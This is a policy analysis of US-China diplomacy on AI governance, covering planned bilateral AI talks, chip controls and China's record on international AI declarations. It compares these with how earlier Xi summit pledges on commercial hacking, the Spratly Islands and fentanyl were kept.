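Beijing did not publish a comparable agenda. He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and the US trade representative by video on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) mentions trade and China's "serious concern" over American restrictions, but not AI. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) describes Xie's speech as being about stable relations and cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and mentions AI only in its account of Bessent's remarks.

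The two governments had promised in September to hold the next session in November. United Daily News reported that they had confirmed 27 November and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants online and in person. No other known source gives that date. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still said only that the session was due that month. It ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system, a topic close to Bessent's first item.

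By early December, it was not publicly known whether the session had taken place. Neither government was known to have announced it, and there was no account of who attended or what they decided. The lack of news after only a few days is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since China's Commerce Ministry took four days to describe the September session. But the ministry had been fairly open about other talks under the same negotiators. It announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, and it described the first meeting of the board's agriculture group in Beijing, as UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reports. So the AI session may have been delayed or held quietly. Washington could perhaps also count the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

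Most of what the two countries have agreed about AI is too vague for outsiders to check. A meeting in November is one of the few exceptions, so missing that date would matter more than a short delay usually does.

### Chips, Congress and the next summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on advanced chips. The older controls mainly restricted sales to China, so Chinese companies could get around them by renting computing power in data centres abroad. The new rules restrict that remote access.

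The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States shut off both, China would lose about two-fifths of the total, though the actual loss would depend on enforcement.

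China's Commerce Ministry complained that the rules violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Xi still met Trump, and on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The extension runs to 27 January 2027, roughly when the trade truce ends, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

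Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The rule itself is plausibly separate, because a country can keep humans involved in its decisions whatever chips it has. Competition could more easily affect the talks needed to define the rule, because Bessent and He also handle the trade dispute. In the same interview, Bessent defended the chip restrictions and called for American laboratories to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, hackers were using in cyberattacks.

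The chip rules also followed the midterm elections, in which Trump's Republicans lost Congress to the Democrats. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's friendly tone in Shenzhen showed the result had not changed his basic approach to China. But that approach is of limited use to Beijing if Trump can deliver less. According to The Straits Times, the defeat and a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, strengthened the Americans who want tougher measures against China.

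Trump can make a military promise of this kind without Congress, because as commander-in-chief he can order American forces to keep humans involved. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but a political commitment requires no vote. Xi has also pressed for looser chip controls, which have become riskier for Trump to offer because Congress could try to tighten the controls by law. Xi may therefore expect less in return for anything he offers on AI.

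The Democratic victory could improve the chances of a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, which would make the incident channel more useful. Some Democrats want much stricter rules, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, a far bigger step than mandatory reporting. But Trump could veto a reporting law.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. The agenda was already crowded, because the trade truce expires on 10 January and the governments had not finished a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine*, notes that the new duties stay near the truce's ceiling and suggests that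 Trump could use them to look tough after lobbying for Huang's return to Nvidia.

Xi has his own reasons to keep relations calm, with a Party leadership congress due in 2027. If he did agree to the military rule in Shenzhen, he would give up little by repeating it in a Miami readout, provided the wording stayed loose. By early December, there was no public sign that either government planned to include it.

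## Commitments China has made without a US president

Two weeks before Xi met Biden at Woodside, China endorsed an international declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. A vice minister represented China at the summit, and Biden did not attend. China has therefore made at least one commitment on AI without a meeting between Xi and a US president, but this one case does not show which kinds of commitment it will make that way.

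The table lists the main texts and China's position on each, using the five-level scale (level 1 means a subject was discussed, and level 3 means both sides stated a principle).

| Text | Who acted for China | China | United States | China's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Vice minister | Endorsed | Endorsed | 3 |
| American UN resolution, March 2024 | UN mission | Co-sponsored | Proposed | 3 |
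| France-China declaration, May 2024 | Xi | Agreed | Not a party | 3 |
| Chinese UN resolution, July 2024 | UN ambassador | Proposed | Co-sponsored | 3 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Vice premier | Endorsed | Declined | 3 |
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Ambassador | Endorsed | Endorsed | 3 |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Deputy director general | Declined | Endorsed | 1 |
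| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | UN mission | Abstained | Voted against | 1 |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | No signatory | Declined | Declined | 1 |

### General principles for civilian AI

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the opening session that Beijing was ready to help build an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).

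In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to identify shared risks, write national policies based on those risks, and support an international network of safety research.

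This was stronger language on risk than Beijing used after Woodside, when its readout did not mention the dangers of AI. On this point, a vice minister had accepted more in a group of 28 countries than China publicly attributed to Xi two weeks later. But the declaration is only at the third level, because its signatories agreed on a common text without specifying what each would do. They also noted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances".

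On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies went further and supported testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments planned to share results where they safely could. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The group wanted to work with governments that had "aligned interests", and the hosts may not have wanted China there, so its absence does not prove that it refused. In May 2024, when ministers met in Seoul to follow up on Bletchley, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, but China did not join them.

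China and the United States supported each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which encouraged governments to promote safe and trustworthy systems and protect human rights. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution introduced by Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, also without a vote and with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors. The Chinese resolution was about helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. It also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a provision Beijing could cite against American chip controls.

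Neither resolution binds anyone, and both leave out military uses. Co-sponsoring is also one of the weaker ways to support a principle, since a co-sponsor endorses a recommendation to every country but makes no promise of its own. The exchange still shows that the two governments could agree on general wording about AI through their diplomats in New York while they were taking half a year to arrange one day of talks in Geneva.

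Xi made one of these commitments in person, during his state visit to France. On 6 May 2024, eight days before the Geneva talks, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, in which they supported safe and trustworthy AI, international cooperation and a central role for the UN. This leader-level agreement with a Western nuclear power was about as substantive as the Bletchley Declaration.

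France had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2022, so Xi could have announced the same principle alongside Macron. China first did so six months later, in Lima with Biden. This is some evidence that the pledge required an American president. However, there is no sign that Macron asked for it, while Sullivan had been asking for months.

In February 2025 France hosted the next AI summit, in Paris. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative, and China joined about 60 countries in a statement that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and that governments should prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Vice President JD Vance attended for the United States, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. China therefore doesn't need a US president to be present, or the United States to sign, in order to endorse principles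 on AI.

### Military AI from The Hague to A Coruña

The military texts come mainly from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states agreed to the REAIM "call to action", including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, represented China.

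The call was easy to accept. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) says the call was meant to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda. Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that human rights experts complained it was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that an AI could escalate a conflict. Still, an ambassador had accepted a principle about military AI without Xi or a US president present.

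At the same conference, the United States presented its own, more detailed declaration on military AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. China did not join it. China may have objected to the extra detail or to the American authorship, but it is hard to tell which.

China declined to endorse the "blueprint for action" at the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, while the United States endorsed it. The Chinese delegation did join the summit's ministerial-level dialogue, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Ma Shengkun, deputy director general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the delegation, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024).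 A deputy director general ranks well below a vice minister.

Ma, a deputy director general, told the conference that all countries, and especially the major powers, should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Two months later, China's Foreign Ministry used the same phrase to describe what Xi had agreed with Biden in Lima. Ma had therefore already publicly stated one of the two military principles from the Lima summit, and only the nuclear principle was new for China.

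Beijing did not say why it declined the Seoul blueprint. The blueprint's nuclear clause, which was broader than the later Lima pledge, is an obvious possible reason, but it seems to be only part of the explanation. China also declined the final document of the third conference, held at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, and so did the United States. That document has no clause on nuclear weapons, although an expert commission set up by the earlier conferences had recommended a binding agreement on the subject, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

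Support from other governments had shrunk too. On the final day, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Some delegates blamed tensions between the US and its European allies. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

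The document was more concrete than the call to action from The Hague. Its signatories encourage each other to keep records that investigators can follow after an accident, review new AI weapons for legality, and appoint an official responsible for military AI (REAIM, 2026). They also suggest that countries exchange information about how they supervise such systems, visit each other's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and a government can withhold information to protect its national security.

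Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not accept them. That may explain why neither the United States nor China endorsed the text at A Coruña. It is a weaker explanation for Seoul, where China did not endorse the text even after the United States had.

### The UN as the "main channel"

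Beijing's stated objection to such conferences is that AI governance belongs at the United Nations. At The Hague in 2023, China recommended working through the UN, and its delegates repeated this in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that China had moved towards the American approach. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun restated China's preference for the UN and said China would also talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). On this view, the China-US AI dialogue supplements the UN's work.

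The preference serves Chinese interests. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries form the majority and many want cheaper access to AI. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation asked for those countries to have more say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). UN debates about access also tend to raise questions about American export controls. In September 2026, Fu Cong told the Security Council that some major powers were trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian outlet CNews.

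The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar one in committee. It said the text risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that 166 countries voted for the 2025 resolution and five, not including China, voted against it.

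Beijing prefers to address AI through the United Nations, but it abstained there in a vote on nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, demanding "human control and oversight" over the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Xi had endorsed human control in Lima a year earlier.

China's abstention may still be consistent with the Lima pledge. The resolution covers the whole nuclear command system, as RSIS explains, including the warnings and orders that the pledge leaves out. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming human control, which the two presidents had not promised to do. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States, which had accepted a broad version of the principle in 2022, voted against the resolution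 because they thought it ignored the benefits of AI in nuclear command. According to RSIS, China had similar reasons but abstained.

UN agreement on civilian AI has also become harder to reach. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted both the American and the Chinese resolutions without a vote. On 25 November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, and the United States and the European Union objected. CNews lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors, but not China.

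### Rank or cost

These cases may mean that Chinese officials can accept general principles in a large group, but that promises to a single country or limits on the armed forces require Xi's involvement. The first part is well supported, since an ambassador, a vice minister and a vice premier all accepted such principles on China's behalf.

China does not seem to need a leader-level meeting of any kind to endorse a general principle on military AI. It joined the call to action on military AI at The Hague through an ambassador. In November 2026, Wang Yi and the Dutch foreign minister issued a joint statement on governing military AI, to which Xi was not a party. Chinese diplomats had also advocated human control of weapon systems at the UN in 2021.

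The nuclear pledge in Lima is the only clear case of Xi accepting something that officials had not. Unlike any REAIM or UN text that China has endorsed, it applied to one military decision. This record fits the rule that specific military limits require Xi's involvement, but the rule is based on a single success and a few refusals.

In these cases, a more senior Chinese representative also did not bring a stronger commitment. Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing in Paris and Xi with Macron all made commitments at the third level, and the Paris summit statement was no more demanding than the Bletchley one. Beijing probably chooses whom to send based on its relationship with the host and the event's prestige, after diplomats have settled most of the text.

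Xi may still play a part in commitments that junior officials sign. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, he announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme. The initiative called on developers to always keep AI under human control, and on major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI. When Wu and Ma spoke abroad, they could draw on positions Xi had already approved. The initiative was also the source of the formula that Xi repeated to Trump in Washington and Shenzhen three years later. Officials may need Xi's approval for a new principle, but he can give it without meeting a US president.

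A more sceptical explanation is that China signs anything that requires no sacrifice from it, whatever the rank of the officials involved. This explains most of its civilian commitments. The Bletchley Declaration required no change to any Chinese model, and in its UN resolution China asked other countries for things it wanted. The explanation also fits the refusals fairly well, since China turned down texts as they became more specific.

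But the practical burden of a commitment doesn't fully explain whether China accepts it. China didn't endorse the A Coruña document, even though it was voluntary and so full of exceptions that China could have signed it and changed nothing. China was also slow to accept the Lima pledge, which probably required little of it too.

The relevant drawback of endorsing a document may be that others can then ask what a government has done. If China had endorsed the A Coruña document, a Dutch diplomat could ask a year later for the name of the official responsible for military AI, or when foreign officers might visit a Chinese testing centre. Beijing could refuse, but it would have to do so in public. The diplomat could ask much less about the call to action from The Hague, because almost any army can describe its use of AI as responsible.

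The United States has behaved in much the same way. It accepted general texts at Bletchley and The Hague, went further than China in Seoul, and then rejected the texts in Paris and A Coruña after Trump took office. This shift suggests that leaders matter there too, but through elections and instructions at home rather than meetings with foreign counterparts.

A specific promise that placed almost no burden on China would help to separate the two explanations. China could, for example, agree at a UN meeting to name an office that receives reports of AI accidents. If an ambassador accepted that without a new instruction from Xi, the burden of a promise would seem to matter more than the rank of the person making it. The incident channel with the United States is close to such a case, but it grew out of a summit mandate, so it is consistent with both explanations.

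## How earlier summit pledges held: cyber theft, the South China Sea and fentanyl

Outsiders can check little of what Xi has promised American presidents about AI, but three of his older promises on other subjects are easier to judge. In September 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a text against hacking companies for trade secrets. On the day they announced it, Xi told a press conference that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands. In December 2018 he agreed to control every variety of the drug fentanyl, and China changed its law five months later. None of these promises was a treaty, so how binding they were is best judged by whether China did what Xi had said.

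### The agreement on commercial hacking

American officials had complained for years about Chinese hackers who stole designs and business plans from US companies. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against foreigners involved in serious hacking, and on 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing a list of Chinese targets. Pacific Forum thought the leak was timed to force action before Xi's state visit in September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, had apparently given a similar warning in Beijing in August.

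Xi sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington from 9 to 12 September as his special envoy. Meng was a Politburo member who ran the Party commission overseeing the police and the courts. According to The Diplomat (2015), he brought officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the Cyberspace Administration. The list includes no army officials, although the five Chinese officials whom the United States had charged with commercial hacking were all army officers. The Treasury, the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies took part for the United States, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*.

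Fortune (2015), citing anonymous officials, reported that officials claimed "substantial agreement" after an all-night session and that Washington held back the sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. A news report, *China, U.S. reach important consensus on cyber security* (2015), announced the result before Xi had left China. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat of sanctions "seemed to have worked".

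On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. They issued no joint statement, but each government published the terms. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also says more generally, in its section on technology trade, that states "should not" conduct or knowingly support such theft.

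The promise was narrow and did not restrict spying for political or military purposes, which both countries do and which the Obama administration regarded as legitimate. Earlier that year the United States had discovered the theft of millions of federal personnel records, and American officials suspected China. The agreement would not have prohibited such a theft. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, responded to the theft with something like professional admiration.

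Under the agreement, each government would answer the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, investigate cybercrime coming from its territory and report back on the results, according to the White House text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The two sides also planned a hotline for disputes about these requests. Because the agreed text set out what each government would do, the agreement was at the fourth level of the five-level scale, which also covers domestic legal acts.

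The best-known evidence on whether China complied comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins over nearly three and a half years, 182 of them in the United States, by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or in its interests. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

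But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. It treated the agreement as one of several influences. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations. In May 2014 the United States had indicted the five army officers, the first such charges against employees of a foreign state. The timing of the decline fits both the indictment and the military reforms.

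FireEye's count is also limited because the company sees mainly its customers' networks and can't tell a hacker who has stopped from one who has become harder to detect. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. In spring 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors, although FireEye saw no data theft there.

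Even a proven theft might not have broken the agreement, which covered only theft for certain purposes. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Either an air force or a commercial competitor could use that software, so to establish the purpose of the theft, an investigator would have to know who received the files in China and what they did with them.

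American officials later concluded that China had broken its 2015 commitment. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated the commitment. Beijing denied the accusations. The Trump administration was then fighting a trade war with China and had reason to publicise such cases, but security companies had also reported a revival of Chinese commercial hacking.

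The regular meetings had lapsed by then. The senior dialogue met three times by the end of 2016, and in 2017 Trump and Xi replaced it with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once. The sanctions threat that had brought Meng to Washington had also faded. China therefore seems to have complied at least partly for a year or two, while it was under pressure and had to answer questions at regular meetings. It is hard to tell how much of that restraint came from Xi's promise.

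### The statement on the Spratly Islands

Several governments claim the Spratlys, a group of islands and reefs in the South China Sea that China calls the Nansha Islands. By September 2015 China had built artificial islands on seven reefs and was adding runways to some of them. At the White House with Obama, Xi said the work did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization", as Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) reported.

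Officials had negotiated the terms on hacking but not this sentence, which reportedly surprised the Americans. Xi did not say which weapons or buildings would count as militarisation, and the two governments set up no meetings to discuss it. The statement falls short of even the third level of the scale, a principle stated by both sides, because Obama made no matching promise.

Xi weakened the promise that same day by saying that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times. If Beijing regards a reef as part of China, it can treat guns there as ordinary national defence. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, asked whether he meant to give artificial islands the same status as natural ones.

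Beijing at first emphasised the civilian uses of its outposts in the Spratlys. On 10 October 2015 its Foreign Ministry spoke about two new lighthouses there. But over the next few years China built hangars for fighter aircraft on the three largest outposts. In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, published satellite images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven outposts. In May 2018 American media, citing US intelligence, reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. Admiral John Aquilino, then the US commander in the region, said in March 2022 that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands.

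Beijing did not admit to changing its position. In December 2016 its Defence Ministry called the facilities legitimate self-defence and compared them to readying a slingshot when someone makes a show of force at your door. After the missile reports, the Foreign Ministry said China was entitled to defend its territory and the installations threatened nobody. Chinese officials also accused the United States of militarising the area by sending warships and aircraft. These arguments amount to defining "militarisation" as preparation to attack others, which would exclude purely defensive weapons.

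The explanation doesn't convincingly describe how Obama's officials, or most people listening, would have understood Xi's statement, but it is harder to dismiss as a legal argument. Unlike the French declarations on nuclear tests, the statement described only an intention, without a date or a definition, and a government can change its intentions.

Xi's pledge failed because Beijing wanted the bases more than it feared criticism, and Washington had offered nothing that it could withdraw. Poor information was not the cause, since commercial satellites photographed the construction month by month and anyone could compare the pictures with Xi's words.

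### Fentanyl from promise to law

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid painkiller, potent enough for traffickers to send many doses in a small parcel. In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).

China had been banning fentanyl variants one at a time. By late 2018 it controlled 25 of them, but a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the new version legally. The United States wanted a ban on the whole class, including versions that nobody had made yet. Xi agreed to this at the G20 summit in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, and the White House called it a "wonderful humanitarian gesture", according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). At the same meeting, Trump postponed a planned increase in tariffs on Chinese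 goods. Neither government formally made one promise conditional on the other.

On 1 April 2019 Liu Yuejin of China's National Narcotics Control Commission announced the ban, which took effect on 1 May. Mcneil and Kinetz (2019) noted that it could also make traffickers easier to prosecute. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), China said it had acted partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern". Like the hacking agreement, the ban reached the fourth level of the scale, but it did so by turning Xi's promise into a domestic legal rule that police and customs officers could apply without knowing about the summit.

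Direct shipments of fentanyl from China nearly stopped. American customs officers seized 278 pounds in 2018 but only 11.58 pounds in the first eight months of 2019, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Illicit Fentanyl from China* (2021). That is a fall of about 94 per cent in the monthly average. Four of those eight months came before the ban took effect, so the law cannot explain the whole drop, though some sellers may have stopped early because they knew it was coming. In March 2025 the US State Department reported that officials had still found almost no fentanyl entering directly from China since the ban.

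Xi had therefore kept his promise about fentanyl, but Americans could still buy it. Mexican criminal groups bought precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, mostly from China. Seizures of fentanyl from Mexico rose from 1,500 pounds in 2018 to more than 2,660 in 2019. The US Drug Enforcement Administration had warned in July 2019 that Mexican groups might "fill the void" (DEA, 2019).

Banning precursors one by one led to the same evasion as banning drugs one by one. After China controlled two precursors in February 2018, traffickers began sending another, 4-AP, to Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Mexican groups also found suppliers in India, as a DEA intelligence report describes. Stopping this trade required continuous cooperation between Chinese and American investigators, which the 2018 promise did not include.

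China could interrupt that cooperation much more easily than it could repeal the law. The Congressional Research Service (2023) described relations over drug control as "severely strained since 2020". On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation along with several other channels. But it left the ban on fentanyl in force, because repealing it would have damaged China's own drug policy and exposed Beijing to blame for American deaths.

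Mexico also had trouble getting help during the suspension. In April 2023 its president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said he had asked Xi to help control shipments from China. A Chinese spokesperson replied that there was "no such thing as illegal trafficking of fentanyl between China and Mexico", according to Mexico News Daily's *China tightens exports of fentanyl precursor chemicals to Mexico*. The two countries still formed a working group on precursors later that year.

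Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume cooperation on drug control. Washington removed a Chinese police forensic institute from a trade blacklist after Beijing had objected to its listing. A joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024, and China placed controls on three more fentanyl precursors that year. By June 2025 it had controlled every fentanyl precursor on the international list. But Trump had by then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and Beijing said the tariffs had dealt cooperation "a heavy blow".

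The Busan agreement of October 2025 tied China's chemical export controls to American tariffs more openly. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of others worldwide, while the United States would cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points. In November, China's Commerce Ministry and other agencies restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico.

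The US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariffs in February 2026, which removed the concession China had received. Beijing still added three chemicals to its export controls in May and two in September, making 18 in all, ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. This suggests that the tariff cut was not the only reason for the controls. However, both additions coincided with meetings between Xi and Trump, so Beijing may have held them back to offer at summits. Washington still wants China to put the chemicals permanently on its list of controlled substances, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

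China's enforcement has been less impressive than its rules. The State Department's 2025 report called it "uneven and opaque" and said that Beijing often failed to act against companies selling chemicals that were not yet on its list. In March 2026 Chinese state media reported seven arrests of precursor traffickers and legal measures against 12 other people, the first such publicity in years. Slodkowski and Martina (2026) reported in *China makes arrests on fentanyl networks but US wants convictions* that Washington wanted convictions. In August China arrested 21 people on information from American investigators.

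American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 77,700 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. In testimony to Congress, Liu (2026) warned against treating this as proof that Chinese controls worked, though she thought they might have contributed, alongside better treatment, wider use of the overdose drug naloxone and changes among Mexican cartels. According to the Russian news agency Prime, Trump claimed after the Shenzhen summit that fentanyl arriving by sea had fallen by 97 per cent. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence about the total amount entering the country, because most of the drug has come by land from Mexico.

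### Which features went with compliance

The table compares these promises with those on AI. It lists the 2025 precursor controls as a separate promise because they involved new terms.

| Promise | Matching texts | Responsible agency named | Chinese legal act | What China received | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes | Yes | None known | No sanctions, same promise from the US | Sometimes |
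| Spratly Islands, 2015 | No | No | None known | Nothing known | Yes |
| Fentanyl, 2018 | No | Yes, in 2019 | Yes | Delay in tariffs | Mostly |
| Precursors, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Tariff cut | Partly |
| AI talks, Woodside 2023 | On holding talks | No | None known | Same promise | Yes |
| Nuclear decisions, Lima 2024 | Yes | No | None known | Same promise | No |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Yes | Heads of the trade teams | None known | Same promise | Yes, if no meeting occurs |
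| AI incident channel, 2026 | Yes | No | None known | Same promise | Rarely |
| Military AI, Shenzhen 2026 | No | No | None known | Unclear | Rarely |

Summit pledges have held best when China changed its law to carry them out. Its ban on fentanyl survived the trade war and the suspension of 2022, when Beijing was willing to cancel almost any cooperation that Washington valued. Naming an agency also helped, because that agency had to write the rule and answer for it. But the hacking agreement broke down even though it named agencies.

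A shared text made only a limited difference. The hacking agreement had one and lasted a few years at most, while the fentanyl promise began as separate statements by the two governments. The hacking text did let American officials say in 2018 exactly what they thought China had violated, whereas on the Spratlys they had to argue about what a word meant.

The Spratly bases show that being able to see a breach was not enough to make China comply. Seeing a breach probably matters more when the other side can respond. Obama could threaten sanctions over hacking, and Trump could raise tariffs over fentanyl, but neither had a comparable response to a runway China had already built.

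Three subjects are too few to separate these influences, especially since fentanyl had nearly all the favourable features and the Spratlys had almost none. The subjects also differed in how much China had to give up. Xi could ban fentanyl without weakening the state, whereas the Spratly bases served a territorial claim that he would not abandon. Beijing might also pass a law and assign an agency only when it already intends to comply, in which case pressing it for a law against something it wants to keep would achieve little.

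Another difference, which may matter most for AI, is whom the promises restrained. The state enforced the fentanyl ban against private sellers, while the promises on hacking and the Spratlys required China's own intelligence services and armed forces to restrain themselves. The Lima and Shenzhen promises also depend on the armed forces restraining themselves. Xi made the Spratly statement in public but not the military promise from Shenzhen, which is weaker in that respect.

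The incident channel most resembles the hacking agreement, which also relied on each government answering the other's messages. In 2015, the two sides named the agencies involved and planned regular reviews of their replies, but the AI texts of September 2026 include neither step. If China ordered AI companies to report serious incidents to a particular ministry, the channel would be closer to the fentanyl model, but the order would not make the army or the intelligence services report their own operations.

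## Why China's commitments to Washington come from Xi

China's promises on hacking, the Spratlys and fentanyl all came out of meetings between Xi and an American president, as did nearly all the AI promises it has made only to the United States. The levels in this table come from the five-level scale.

| Commitment | Who prepared it | Who announced it | Did both sides write it down? | Level | What followed by early December 2026 |
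|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI, Woodside 2023 | Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi | Biden, then both governments | Yes, but with different purposes | 2 | One meeting, in Geneva |
| Human control of nuclear decisions, Lima 2024 | Sullivan and Wang | Both governments | Yes | 3 | No known official follow-up |
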